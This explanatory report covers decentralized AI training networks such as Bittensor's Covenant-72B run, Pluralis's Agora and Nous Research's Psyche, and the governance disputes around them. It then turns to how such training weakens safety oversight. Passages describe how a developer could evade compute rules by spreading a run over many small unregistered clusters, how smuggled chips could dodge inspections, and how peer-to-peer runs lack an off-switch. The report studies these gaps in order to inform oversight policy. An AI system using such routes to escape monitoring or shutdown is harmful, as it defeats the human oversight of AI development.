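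Covenant AI ran three subnets on the Bittensor network. Templar (Subnet 3) trained Covenant-72B, Basilica supplied computing power, and Grail did further training. On 9 April 2026, the month after the model's release, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He said that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled the network, although nobody was supposed to, and called its governance "decentralization theatre".

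The cryptocurrency news site The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) that Dare also made four specific allegations. Steeves answered them the next day, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

| Dare's allegation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended emissions to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no power to suspend emissions. He sold some of the subnets' tokens because the subnets weren't running, and this changed emissions as any sale does. |
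| He took away the team's power to moderate its own community channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator. |
| He declared the subnets' infrastructure obsolete without consulting anyone. | He wasn't sure what this meant. |
| He used large, visible token sales to put pressure on the company. | The sales came to less than 1 per cent of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the same right to trade as anyone else. |

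The two accounts of the emissions are partly compatible. Steeves denied having a switch that turns rewards off, but acknowledged that his token sales changed them. Someone who holds enough of a subnet's tokens can therefore reduce its rewards without any special privilege. Neither man's published statements show how far the rewards fell. Steeves also said that the subnets were already destroying nearly all the rewards they would normally pay out. If so, contributors lost little from his sales, but the sales could still have reduced the share that went to Covenant AI as the subnets' owner.

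Within hours of the announcement, Dare sold subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO, or roughly $10 million, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism*. TAO Daily, a news site that generally supports Bittensor, reported that many people in the community accused him of cashing out at investors' expense. The sale is a reason to question his motives, but it doesn't affect whether he was right about who controls the network.

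The price of TAO dropped from $338 to $285 in two hours and was around $262 the next morning. A contributor who had kept their pay in TAO lost more than a fifth of its value in less than a day because two other people quarreled.

### What Bittensor's own rules say

Bittensor's documents support part of Dare's complaint. The *Governance* guide explains that a group called the Triumvirate controls software upgrades and other privileged operations, using any two of three keys that belong to the Opentensor Foundation. Bittensor's developer documentation calls this a "centralized model" that helped the network get started but has to change.

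In December 2024, Bittensor's *Governance* page described a further check, a Senate of leading representatives of token holders that had to approve the Triumvirate's proposals by a majority. By mid-2026 the developers had removed the Senate's voting system from the software, and no vote on the blockchain had replaced it.

The documents don't establish that Steeves personally controls the Triumvirate. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* lists the foundation as his affiliation, but the guide doesn't name the key holders. The Block noted that he didn't answer this part of Dare's complaint. His statement that he can't suspend emissions may be accurate for one person acting alone, but two key holders together could change the network's software, presumably including the rules for who gets paid.

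Bittensor plans to add a second stage of approval. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, describes a system that the network had not yet put into use:

1. A member of a selected group of up to 20 proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must approve.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have one to two days to object. Half of the seats go to owners of leading subnets and half to large holders of tokens.
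4. The change takes effect unless at least 51 per cent of the reviewers vote against it.

With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object within two days to block a change. This would still limit the Triumvirate, which currently needs nobody else's consent. But most reviewers would hold their seats because of their wealth or their subnet's market price, so a contributor who only supplies GPUs would probably have no vote.

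### What happened afterwards

Covenant-72B remained available because the team had already published the final weights and earlier checkpoints under an Apache licence. Dare said that Covenant AI would continue its work elsewhere and soon announce new projects. Another project, OpenAgents, reported in *OAPN #3 — Templar Merge* that some people connected to Templar had joined it.

TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* reports that Steeves restarted Subnet 3 within four days, under the name Teutonic. Dare still held the key that made him the subnet's registered owner, but this didn't let him prevent the restart. Steeves presumably succeeded because validators with enough tokens ran his new software. He asked people not to buy the subnet's token until the question of ownership was settled.

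The new system accepted work done on any hardware, so contributors did not need eight B200s. But it gave all rewards to whoever had trained the current best model, whereas Templar had used updates from about 17 nodes in a typical round. It is unclear how many of Covenant-72B's 70 or more participants stayed.

Covenant AI could keep collecting money from subnets it had abandoned. Learn Bittensor's *Conviction* explains that a subnet's owner receives 18 per cent of its emissions and, under the old rules, kept this income even after they stopped managing the subnet. TAO Daily's *Bittensor Community Presses Const on the Conviction Upgrade* reported that the payments would end only when token holders reclaimed the three subnets under a new system.

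That system lets people lock up a subnet's tokens to show their commitment, and the person with the highest score can become its owner. Takeovers were not possible until another privileged transaction enabled them, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. A reform meant to give token holders more control therefore needed the Triumvirate to switch it on. In August the network set an 18 per cent threshold for a single account and raised the expected cost of a takeover, according to Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* (2026). An absent owner is now easier to remove, but the replacement needs a lot of money or wealthy backers.

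A subnet can also protect itself from its own founders. The team behind Chutes, another Bittensor subnet, described itself as a group of independent companies with no chief executive and said its funds were locked in a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). It offered to help others set up something similar, according to TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*.

### Agora's gatekeeper

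Control of Agora is much more concentrated, because Pluralis runs most of the services everyone else depends on. The admission service, the Authorizer, also assigns each node to a stage of the model. Pluralis can change the hardware requirements or the number of places without restarting the run.

The Authorizer digitally signs each node's temporary credential. Other nodes can check the signature themselves, so they don't need to contact the Authorizer every time they connect. If the Authorizer went offline, existing contributors could keep working until their credentials expired, but no new contributors could join.

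During the Pluralis-8B run, the Authorizer rejected 99.98 per cent of 3.3 million requests. That figure overstates how strict the screening was, because many computers sent thousands of requests each and 89 per cent of the rejections came when the run was full. But Pluralis deliberately barred most data-centre GPUs, which Agora could have used, to show that the system worked without them.

Pluralis also saved the checkpoints and monitored the run. Its Health Monitor read the messages nodes left for each other in a shared directory, compared the nodes present with the admission records, and alerted staff if a stage was running short of machines. Avraham and colleagues explain that a node's entries disappear from this directory when it leaves, so only Pluralis's database has a lasting record of who took part.

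### Who had the full weights?

Avraham and colleagues write that in Agora "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This was true of the outside contributors. They could join only the five middle stages, which held 20 of the model's 32 blocks. Even if they had all pooled their pieces, they would have lacked the other 12 blocks and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

Pluralis could have assembled the complete model at any time, even if no individual machine ever held all of it. The company had machines in every stage, so together they always held a copy of every part. They also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps.

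In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long and colleagues propose periodically changing the pieces together to make them harder to collect. Suppose one node starts doubling every number it sends, and the next node halves every number it receives. The model's answers stay the same, but a piece saved before the change no longer fits a piece saved after it. The real changes are random and much more complicated. The method would hinder someone who gathers pieces one by one over several weeks, but it wouldn't stop a company with a machine in every stage, because pieces copied at the same moment still fit together.

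### Paying contributors and creating lock-in

Pluralis wants to keep the weights inside the network so that contributors can earn money from the model. Suppose a group spends $10 million training a model and expects to sell 10 trillion tokens of output. To recover its spending, it has to charge $1 per million tokens on top of the cost of running the model. If the weights are public, a hosting company can download them and sell the same output without the extra dollar. Customers will go to the cheaper company, and the people who paid for the training will get nothing.

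The Covenant-72B project avoided this problem by paying contributors during the run in tokens that didn't depend on sales of the model, so the team could give the weights away. But the money had to come from people willing to buy the tokens, and the April crash showed how quickly that income could lose value.

The objection to Pluralis's plan is that it creates a new form of lock-in, because nobody can take the model out of the network. A business that builds a product on the model can't move it to another host if the network raises its prices or bans certain uses. Contributors may have a claim to part of the income, but they can't take the model with them if they leave. With open weights, businesses and contributors could keep using the model even if the network shut down.

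Supporters can reply that a network with many owners is less likely to abuse this power than a single company. That depends on who can change the network's rules. Bittensor has thousands of token holders and contributors, but two key holders can change its software.

Unextractable weights also create a problem with backups. The network needs saved copies in case every machine holding one stage leaves, but a party with copies of every stage can rebuild the model, which the design is meant to prevent anyone from doing. Pluralis had those copies in 2026. A network could divide the backups among several custodians, but some might refuse to cooperate or lose their part. It could also promise to publish the weights once contributors had recovered their costs, which would limit the lock-in to a few years.

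### Psyche's coordinator

Psyche, the network on which Nous Research trained Consilience, moves the coordination to a public blockchain called Solana. As Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* describes it, a smart contract manages the run as follows:

1. The contract waits until enough nodes have joined. They download the latest model from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, or from other participants.
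2. It supplies a random number that determines which data each node trains on and which nodes act as witnesses.
3. The nodes train and exchange updates directly. The witnesses report to the contract on which nodes are taking part.
4. After a fixed period, such as 500 steps, some nodes save the model. Others can then leave or join before the next period starts.

If enough nodes report that another node has stopped responding, the contract removes that node. No company has to run a server for these tasks, so nobody can halt the run by switching one off. Participants can also get the model from each other if Hugging Face removes it.

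But somebody still has to write a smart contract's rules, and the developers of a Solana program can keep a key that lets them change it later. *Democratizing AI* doesn't specify who, if anyone, holds such a key for Psyche, or who may start a run. Psyche can coordinate several runs at once, but the plan was to begin with a permissioned test network and open it up over time. Nous Research also describes finding a practical way to check contributors' work as an open problem. Until that is solved, opening the network to strangers would be risky, so somebody has to choose the participants.

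### Could others continue without the founders?

One way to test a network's independence is to ask whether it could keep running if its founders left. The remaining participants would need the software, the model, the network's records and enough hardware to use them.

Copying the software is usually the easiest part of leaving. Pluralis and Nous Research have both published their code. A group that wanted to leave Agora would have to set up its own Authorizer, because Pluralis's Authorizer rejects modified software and existing nodes accept only its signature. It would also need machines for the first and last stages.

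Having a model's weights may not be enough to use or develop it independently. Dendrite Holdings released Teutonic-I under an Apache licence, which gives people the legal right to use it. But according to its model card, the tokenizer files (the rules for dividing text into tokens) are missing, so people can't easily run the model. The training datasets are also unnamed, which makes it harder to continue the original training. People may still manage to build on the weights. *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*, posted by another account, appears to be a version trained further on longer texts.

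Resuming a run exactly where it stopped takes still more data, including the optimizer's running averages. For Covenant-72B, it also takes the changes each node had stored but not yet sent. A new group could continue training without this data, but the model might get slightly worse until the averages built up again.

The network's records matter most when contributors expect to be paid. Anyone can copy a public blockchain's list of balances, though the copied tokens are worth something only if people will buy them. Pluralis, however, keeps the lasting record of who contributed to Pluralis-8B in its own database. To share a model's income, contributors need a copy of the record that the company can't change or withhold.

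A network could test its dependence on its founders before an emergency by turning off their services for a day. Agora would have failed immediately in 2026, since nobody else ran the first and last stages. Covenant-72B would pass the part of the test concerning the model, because its weights are published. Yet when Steeves restarted Subnet 3, he began with a new and much smaller model. The licence allowed anyone to continue training the 72-billion-parameter model, but each participant would have needed hardware on the scale of eight B200s.

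## What does decentralized training take away from safety oversight?

If a training network can carry on without its founders, a government may have nobody to supervise or order to stop. Today's methods of overseeing AI development mostly rely on there being someone in charge and on training happening in a few large places.

Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centres it needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating compute instead of data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect the buildings and electricity that training requires. Governments can block access to advanced chips, for example through export controls. The number of operations in a training run, its FLOP, is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

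Safety oversight is easier when a few companies own most of the chips. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and in tests with cooperative operators it was right 95 per cent of the time. Once officials know where a training run is and who owns the machines, they can inspect the work or order the owner to stop it. But one cloud company's records don't cover another's customers or privately owned computers, and Ansari notes that the software becomes less accurate when several providers share the training.

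Such rules depend heavily on large clusters. For example, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting of clusters that were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second and joined by links faster than 100 Gb/s. The roughly 135 B200 GPUs that contributed to a typical round of Covenant-72B had a combined rating of about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 1/330 of that threshold, and were joined by ordinary internet connections.

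*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a much stricter system that would let governments halt frontier development if they judged it too dangerous. Governments would ban training above a certain amount of compute and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. The system would fail if people could train a dangerous model across many small clusters exempt from monitoring.

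### Rules written for companies

The main proposals of 2026 are less drastic, but they also assume a small number of identifiable developers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for US legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
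2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block both releases and internal training.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit, such as a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build its successors, would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement.
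5. Legislation would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

A company has obvious places to apply these rules. Managers decide when to begin a run, and an evaluator can sit with the staff who carry it out. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The organisers of Covenant-72B could also have delayed their run, but an evaluator at their office would have learned little about most of the machines used or the people running them.

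In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published other proposals, which differ over how much power the government should have. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests, while the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release. Under either plan, somebody has to submit the model for testing and act on the result.

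Amodei argues that voluntary safety measures aren't enough because a single company that ignores them can endanger the public. The same argument would apply to a decentralized network that could train an equally dangerous model, but a law written only for companies might not cover the network.

### Finding a run

Kryś and colleagues raise four concerns about distributed and decentralized training. One is that governments may not be able to detect it.

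Decentralized training is harder to detect from its electricity use because each site can be small. The largest runs of 2025 used as much electricity as about 80,000 households. A server with eight B200s, the minimum for a Covenant node, draws up to about 14 kilowatts, or as much as 11 households, and from outside it would look like any other business equipment. A large company that spreads its training over five data centres is still easy to find because each site is enormous. Having many owners makes a decentralized run even harder to detect, since no company's records cover the whole run.

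Decentralized runs have been easy to find so far because their organisers advertise them. Covenant-72B's participants registered on a public blockchain, and Pluralis needed publicity to attract volunteers. Anyone can estimate Covenant-72B's FLOP from the published parameter and token counts, whereas outsiders have to guess the compute used in many company runs. Ansari points out that the EU, US and UK have relied on developers to report their own compute figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

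A regulator can know about a training run without knowing who is taking part. Pluralis doesn't personally know many of the people who contributed to Pluralis-8B, and people can register on a blockchain without giving a name. A regulator who read about either run in the news could still have been unable to contact most of the participants.

### Stopping it

A government that believes a model is dangerous may want to stop its training or use. This is difficult when the machines have many owners and no central coordinator. A single company that owns all the machines can switch them off, even if they are spread across many sites.

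Kryś and colleagues worry mainly about fully peer-to-peer networks, in which nodes organise the work among themselves. The methods that let a training run survive a broken computer would also help it survive a court order against one contributor, because the other nodes would continue. Long, the founder of Pluralis, acknowledged this "no off-switch" problem in 2024, and Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution to it.

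The large runs of 2026 did have off-switches, in the form of central services such as Pluralis's averaging machines and Cloudflare's storage.

However, stopping one run might not end the activity. Subnet 3 restarted quickly after its founder, Covenant AI, left, so removing a founder may not be enough either. But Covenant AI left by choice, and no government was trying to stop the work.

Once a large model is trained, running it for many users normally takes a data centre, where an authority can step in to stop it. If volunteers could also run the model together over the internet, that point of control would disappear. Kryś and colleagues think this would be especially serious for AI agents, which can take actions on their own.

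### The spread of capabilities

The third concern is that powerful models will become available to many more people. This depends mainly on whether the developer publishes the weights, not on how the model was trained. A company can train a model in one data centre and publish the weights, while Pluralis trained a model with strangers and kept the full weights to itself.

A model with many owners can still spread before anyone decides to publish it. Every Covenant node held a complete copy during training, so any contributor could have kept or shared one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says frontier developers should protect their whole development environment against internal and external threats. A permissionless run that sends the full model to strangers can't meet that standard. Agora comes closer because its contributors receive only part of the model.

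Once people have copies of a model, nobody can reliably take them back. Barnett notes that the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that nobody has found a way to prove that every copy has been deleted. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few are enough to run it.

Kryś and colleagues argue that publishing a model's weights doesn't put it into widespread use, since most people can't afford the hardware to run it at scale. But if a model could help one person make a biological weapon, a few GPUs would be enough. Governments could still limit dangers that depend on millions of copies working at once by controlling large data centres.

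The remaining concern is that a developer could split a training run across many sites so that no part triggers a reporting rule. This is possible even with a single owner and no published weights.

### Where the legal lines are

Several laws use compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which legal duties apply. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³, to help identify general-purpose models, whose developers have lighter duties, mostly concerning documentation and copyright.

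US states have acted first because federal legislation has largely stalled. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to match California's law more closely (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with a similar law that adds yearly outside audits (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

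| Law | Threshold, in operations | Fullest duties apply to | In effect from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ (a guideline) | See next row | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | Developers of any model above the line | August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Developers that meet a revenue test | January 2027 |
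| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year | January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations to train. That is nearly five times the EU's guideline for general-purpose models, but about 1/21 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold (10²⁵ operations) and 1/210 of the American thresholds (10²⁶). INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below all of these. At the speed Covenant's network achieved, a run would take about four and a half years to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 45 years to reach the American ones.

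A network that crossed the American threshold might still escape most of the duties because of the revenue tests. Under *California SB 53* (2025), as published by AGORA, only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. Developers with less revenue must still publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. New York amended its law to replace the compute test for its strictest duties with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

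California's legislators chose these limits to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. They also wrote into the law that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation might then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A volunteer network with no revenue but a very large training run would be a good test of those definitions.

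Lowering the thresholds would bring more open runs under the law but wouldn't make the law easy to enforce. Epoch AI points out that regulators can't rely on large data centres to enforce rules on models that decentralized networks can train. If volunteers can train a model with 5 × 10²³ operations on their own machines, for example, monitoring large data centres won't be enough to enforce a rule that covers models of that size. At present, the most computation these networks can put into training a model is far below the thresholds for the strictest duties.

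### Who is the developer?

All of these laws place duties on a developer or provider. A regulator could easily have identified the developers of the main 2026 runs, Covenant AI and Pluralis.

In a more open network, different people could hold the roles. Suppose a programmer publishes free training software, and someone known only by a screen name uses it to start a run. 3,000 people lend their GPUs, paid validators score the updates, and a student uploads the finished weights. The run uses more than 10²⁶ operations.

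California's SB 53 covers a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, a definition that best fits whoever started a decentralized training run. The law also counts compute the person intends to use, so duties can apply before training is complete. The initiator is also the most sensible person to ask for an early risk assessment, because they chose the model's design, its data and the length of the run. But a regulator can't easily enforce the law against someone known only by a screen name, and if the participants voted on what to train, there might not be a single initiator.

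The programmer who wrote the training software has a much weaker connection to the model. The same software could train a harmless translation model, and the programmer may not know that the frontier run exists. Holding programmers responsible for every use would discourage people from publishing useful tools. The case for holding them responsible is stronger if they keep a key that lets them change the software during a run, because they can then affect the run.

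Validators could stop a training run while it is under way by accepting no updates. They also earn money from the network, so a fine could influence them. However, a validator like Covenant's mainly checks whether an update improves the model's predictions. That check may give no information about whether the finished model can help someone carry out a cyberattack.

The student who uploads the weights decides when the public gets the model. California requires a developer to write a transparency report before releasing a frontier model for others to use or copy. If the student isn't legally the developer, that duty may fall on somebody who had no control over the release. Rules for publishers also can't keep the model from contributors who already hold full copies.

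Finally, the 3,000 people who lent their GPUs all helped to train the model, but SB 53's definition depends on how much compute a person used, and each of them used only a small part. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the signed one, defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert". A court might treat the whole network as one developer under that wording. It would still have to decide which member should have reported an incident, and whether somebody who lent a gaming card for one night should share a fine of up to $1 million.

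The EU's approach could make the publisher more important. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act defines a provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. This definition would probably cover a company like Covenant AI, but it fits an anonymous, unbranded training run less well.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a network adapts an existing model. Suppose the network had started from a published frontier model and used only 10²⁴ operations to adapt it. Under SB 53, compute from both the original training and later changes counts toward whether a model is a frontier model. But the law's definition of a frontier developer refers to the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", so it's unclear whether the initiator would have a frontier developer's duties. Such cases may arise before a network trains a frontier model from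 scratch, because reinforcement learning works well over slow connections.

### Is the concern premature?

Some researchers think the danger to oversight is overstated. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even if the training is split across several sites. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies know which customers rent large amounts of compute. Linking big sites also requires fibre-optic cables that are hard to lay in secret.

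This argument is strong for large companies that divide their training, but it applies less to volunteers who use their existing internet connections. The supply of chips limits them more. Kryś and colleagues emphasise that communicating less often doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, so export controls still matter. Governments could plausibly track the B200s that Covenant-72B required. Gaming cards like those used for Pluralis-8B are much more widely available, but that run was far smaller.

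The runs also trail the frontier by a long way in both compute and performance, so they are unlikely to produce the most dangerous model first. A model behind the frontier can still be dangerous, however, and better training methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Barnett cites estimates of between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. A run the size of Covenant-72B could match today's models at the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk after 2.8 years at the 3-fold rate, or after about nine months at the 60-fold rate. If networks can use the new methods as well as data centres do, a fixed threshold becomes less protective even if open runs never get larger. Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, as some researchers recommend, would leave more of these runs outside the strictest rules.

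A further objection is that companies have already published models far more capable than Covenant-72B. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralized training by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do. By that standard, a model with 2023-level abilities adds very little danger, because anyone can download Mistral's or Kimi's latest weights. They say government intervention may be unnecessary if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and society has time to develop defences.

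But published weights can also make networks more capable. Adapting a strong open model takes only a small fraction of the compute used to train it, so a network could produce a near-frontier model with a tiny training run of its own. The marginal risk would then depend on how much the extra training improved the model, which a regulator can't determine from the run's FLOP alone.

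## How could open training and safety oversight be combined?

Overseers could check who rents chips, track the chips, place duties on the organisers of a run, or test the finished model. Each would affect small participants differently, and some would undo much of the access that decentralized training provides.

### Customer checks at cloud companies

Governments could require companies that rent out AI chips to find out who their customers are, as banks must. Under the proposals Ansari reviews, a cloud company would verify who owns and runs a customer's business and how the customer plans to use the chips. It could also add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

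An honest small participant would face some paperwork and could no longer rent anonymously. Like billing records, the checks miss privately owned machines and work spread over several cloud companies. According to Transformer, Heim and Pilz suggest that the companies share information through a government programme to catch work spread between them.

The United States has begun to regulate rented chips. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A stricter rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres now need a licence to use advanced chips to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms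 embargo. The rule is meant to stop people from using remote access to get around chip export limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data centre that lends chips to an anonymous training run may have no way to tell whether it needs a licence.

### Tracking the chips

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a coded challenge from a server that times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes t seconds, the chip's distance d from the server is limited:

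d ≤ ct/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server, and servers in other places can narrow down its location. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. In November 2026 Congress was considering adding it to the annual defence bill. The chip industry's trade association had called its requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*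 (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out that the Commerce Department could choose periodic inspections instead of location signals. An owner who expects an inspection can move smuggled chips beforehand.

Tracking chips would cost small owners little money, but they would have to let an authority know where their chips are. It would take years to become effective, because most chips already in use can't be upgraded and a network can mix old chips with new ones. A chip's location also doesn't reveal what it is computing.

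Chips could count their own operations, but Ansari cites estimates that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Chips could also require a licence that expires. In one proposal, a chip without a valid licence would run at 1 per cent of its normal speed. Whoever issued the licences could lock out any user, which is the kind of dependence that supporters of decentralized training want to escape. Several governments could share control of the licences, though nobody has worked out the details.

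Another proposal would limit connections between chips outside an approved group to one gigabyte per second, or 8 Gb/s. That would disrupt a conventional cluster spread over several groups, but the limit is 40 times the minimum connection speed for Pluralis-8B.

### Limits on unregistered clusters

The strictest proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The training runs for INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B fall within the monitored range, so the treaty would have allowed them under supervision.

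Rahman (2026), of MIRI, estimates in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that a well-funded developer could secretly exceed the legal thresholds by linking many clusters that are each too small to register. Rahman therefore recommends adding a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the same as 16 H100s. Because memory determines how large a model one cluster can hold, an evader would have to train a smaller model or split a larger one between clusters, and both waste computation. Rahman estimates that the limit would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ operations by about half. The evader would also need about five times as many sites to get an equally good model, which gives investigators more chances to find one.

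*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) lists this memory limit among the treaty's terms, along with a 25 Gb/s limit on a cluster's network connection. According to the paper, the network limit would probably do little to hinder evaders.

Rahman rates several ways to prevent secret runs:

| Measure | Effect on private groups | Effect on governments | Burden on everyone else |
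|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Capping internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme |

The last column leaves out the burden on honest community projects, because it counts only the burden on people who aren't doing distributed training. A server with eight B200s has about 1,540 gigabytes of memory and the computing power of 18 H100s, by the chip specifications Rahman uses. Every Covenant contributor would therefore have had to register, while a university with a single server of eight H100s would not.

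Barnett, also at MIRI, goes further, suggesting limits on direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent them through the cloud instead. This would keep chips where governments can find them, but small developers would depend on cloud companies again. Barnett's plan for halting AI development would also restrict research that advances distributed training, including the kind of work that made these networks possible.

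### Duties on organisers

A law could require the organiser of a training run to assess risks early, report incidents and set a stopping rule. The rule would state in advance what test result would pause the run and who would decide whether to continue. A volunteer project might not be able to afford specialists for this work, so governments could provide them or apply the duties only to larger runs. The law would fail if the organiser was anonymous or lived in a country that wouldn't enforce it.

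A network could build the stopping rule into its software. Ansari describes proposals in which a large training run can't begin until several parties approve it with digital signatures, though nobody has built a working version. A community run could require the same kind of approval at regular intervals. For example, five reviewers could each hold a key, and the next 500 steps would start only if three of them signed. No single reviewer could then stop the run or force it to continue, and it could proceed with two of them absent.

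The rule would bind only people who kept using that software. In a run like Covenant-72B, where every node has the whole model, contributors who disagreed with the reviewers could remove the rule and continue training. This would be much harder if the organiser ran essential machines, as Pluralis does.

### Testing before release

A US executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of the most capable models. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026).

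If every contributor downloads a full copy of the model during training, the organiser can't test it before outsiders have it. The organiser could keep the weights split between nodes until testing is finished, or test checkpoints during the run and pause training if one looks dangerous. Splitting the weights gives the organiser more control, and contributors would have to trust the organiser to publish the model afterwards.

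The tests also have to consider how other people could change the model. MIRI accepts that nobody can stop people from using published weights, but thinks governments could prevent large modifications. Its proposed treaty would ban further training above 10²³ operations. By the 6ND rule, turning Covenant-72B into a chat model took about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, or a sixteenth of that limit, so people could still adapt models considerably. Testers would need to try such adaptations themselves, which takes money and expertise that a small project may not have. Barnett warns that even then, tests often miss important abilities.

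### What an open run can show overseers

An open run can give outsiders evidence that companies normally keep private. For example, because INTELLECT-1's training data is public, anyone can search it for private letters or instructions for making weapons. Under MIRI's treaty, inspectors would need special access to a company's training data, with safeguards for trade secrets and personal information, but they wouldn't need it for data that is already public.

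Logs and checkpoints let outsiders check how the organisers trained the model. In proof-of-learning, a method Ansari describes, the developer regularly saves the model and records which data it used. A checker can then repeat part of the training and see whether the result matches. For an open run, anyone with suitable hardware could do this without asking permission.

Researchers can also use checkpoints to find out when a model acquired a dangerous ability. Suppose a project saved 100 of them and the last one can write working attacks on software. A researcher could test the 50th, then the 25th or 75th depending on the result, and keep halving the range. If the model never lost the ability after gaining it, about seven tests would find the first checkpoint that has it. The researcher could then examine the data used just before that point and the list of contributors whose updates the network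 had accepted.

However, publishing a checkpoint also releases a model. If contributors hold only parts of the weights, the organisers could first publish the logs and a digital fingerprint of each checkpoint, and share the checkpoints only with testers. When they released the checkpoints later, anyone could check them against the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had replaced them.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also watch for misuse and withdraw the model, which nobody can do once people have downloaded the weights.

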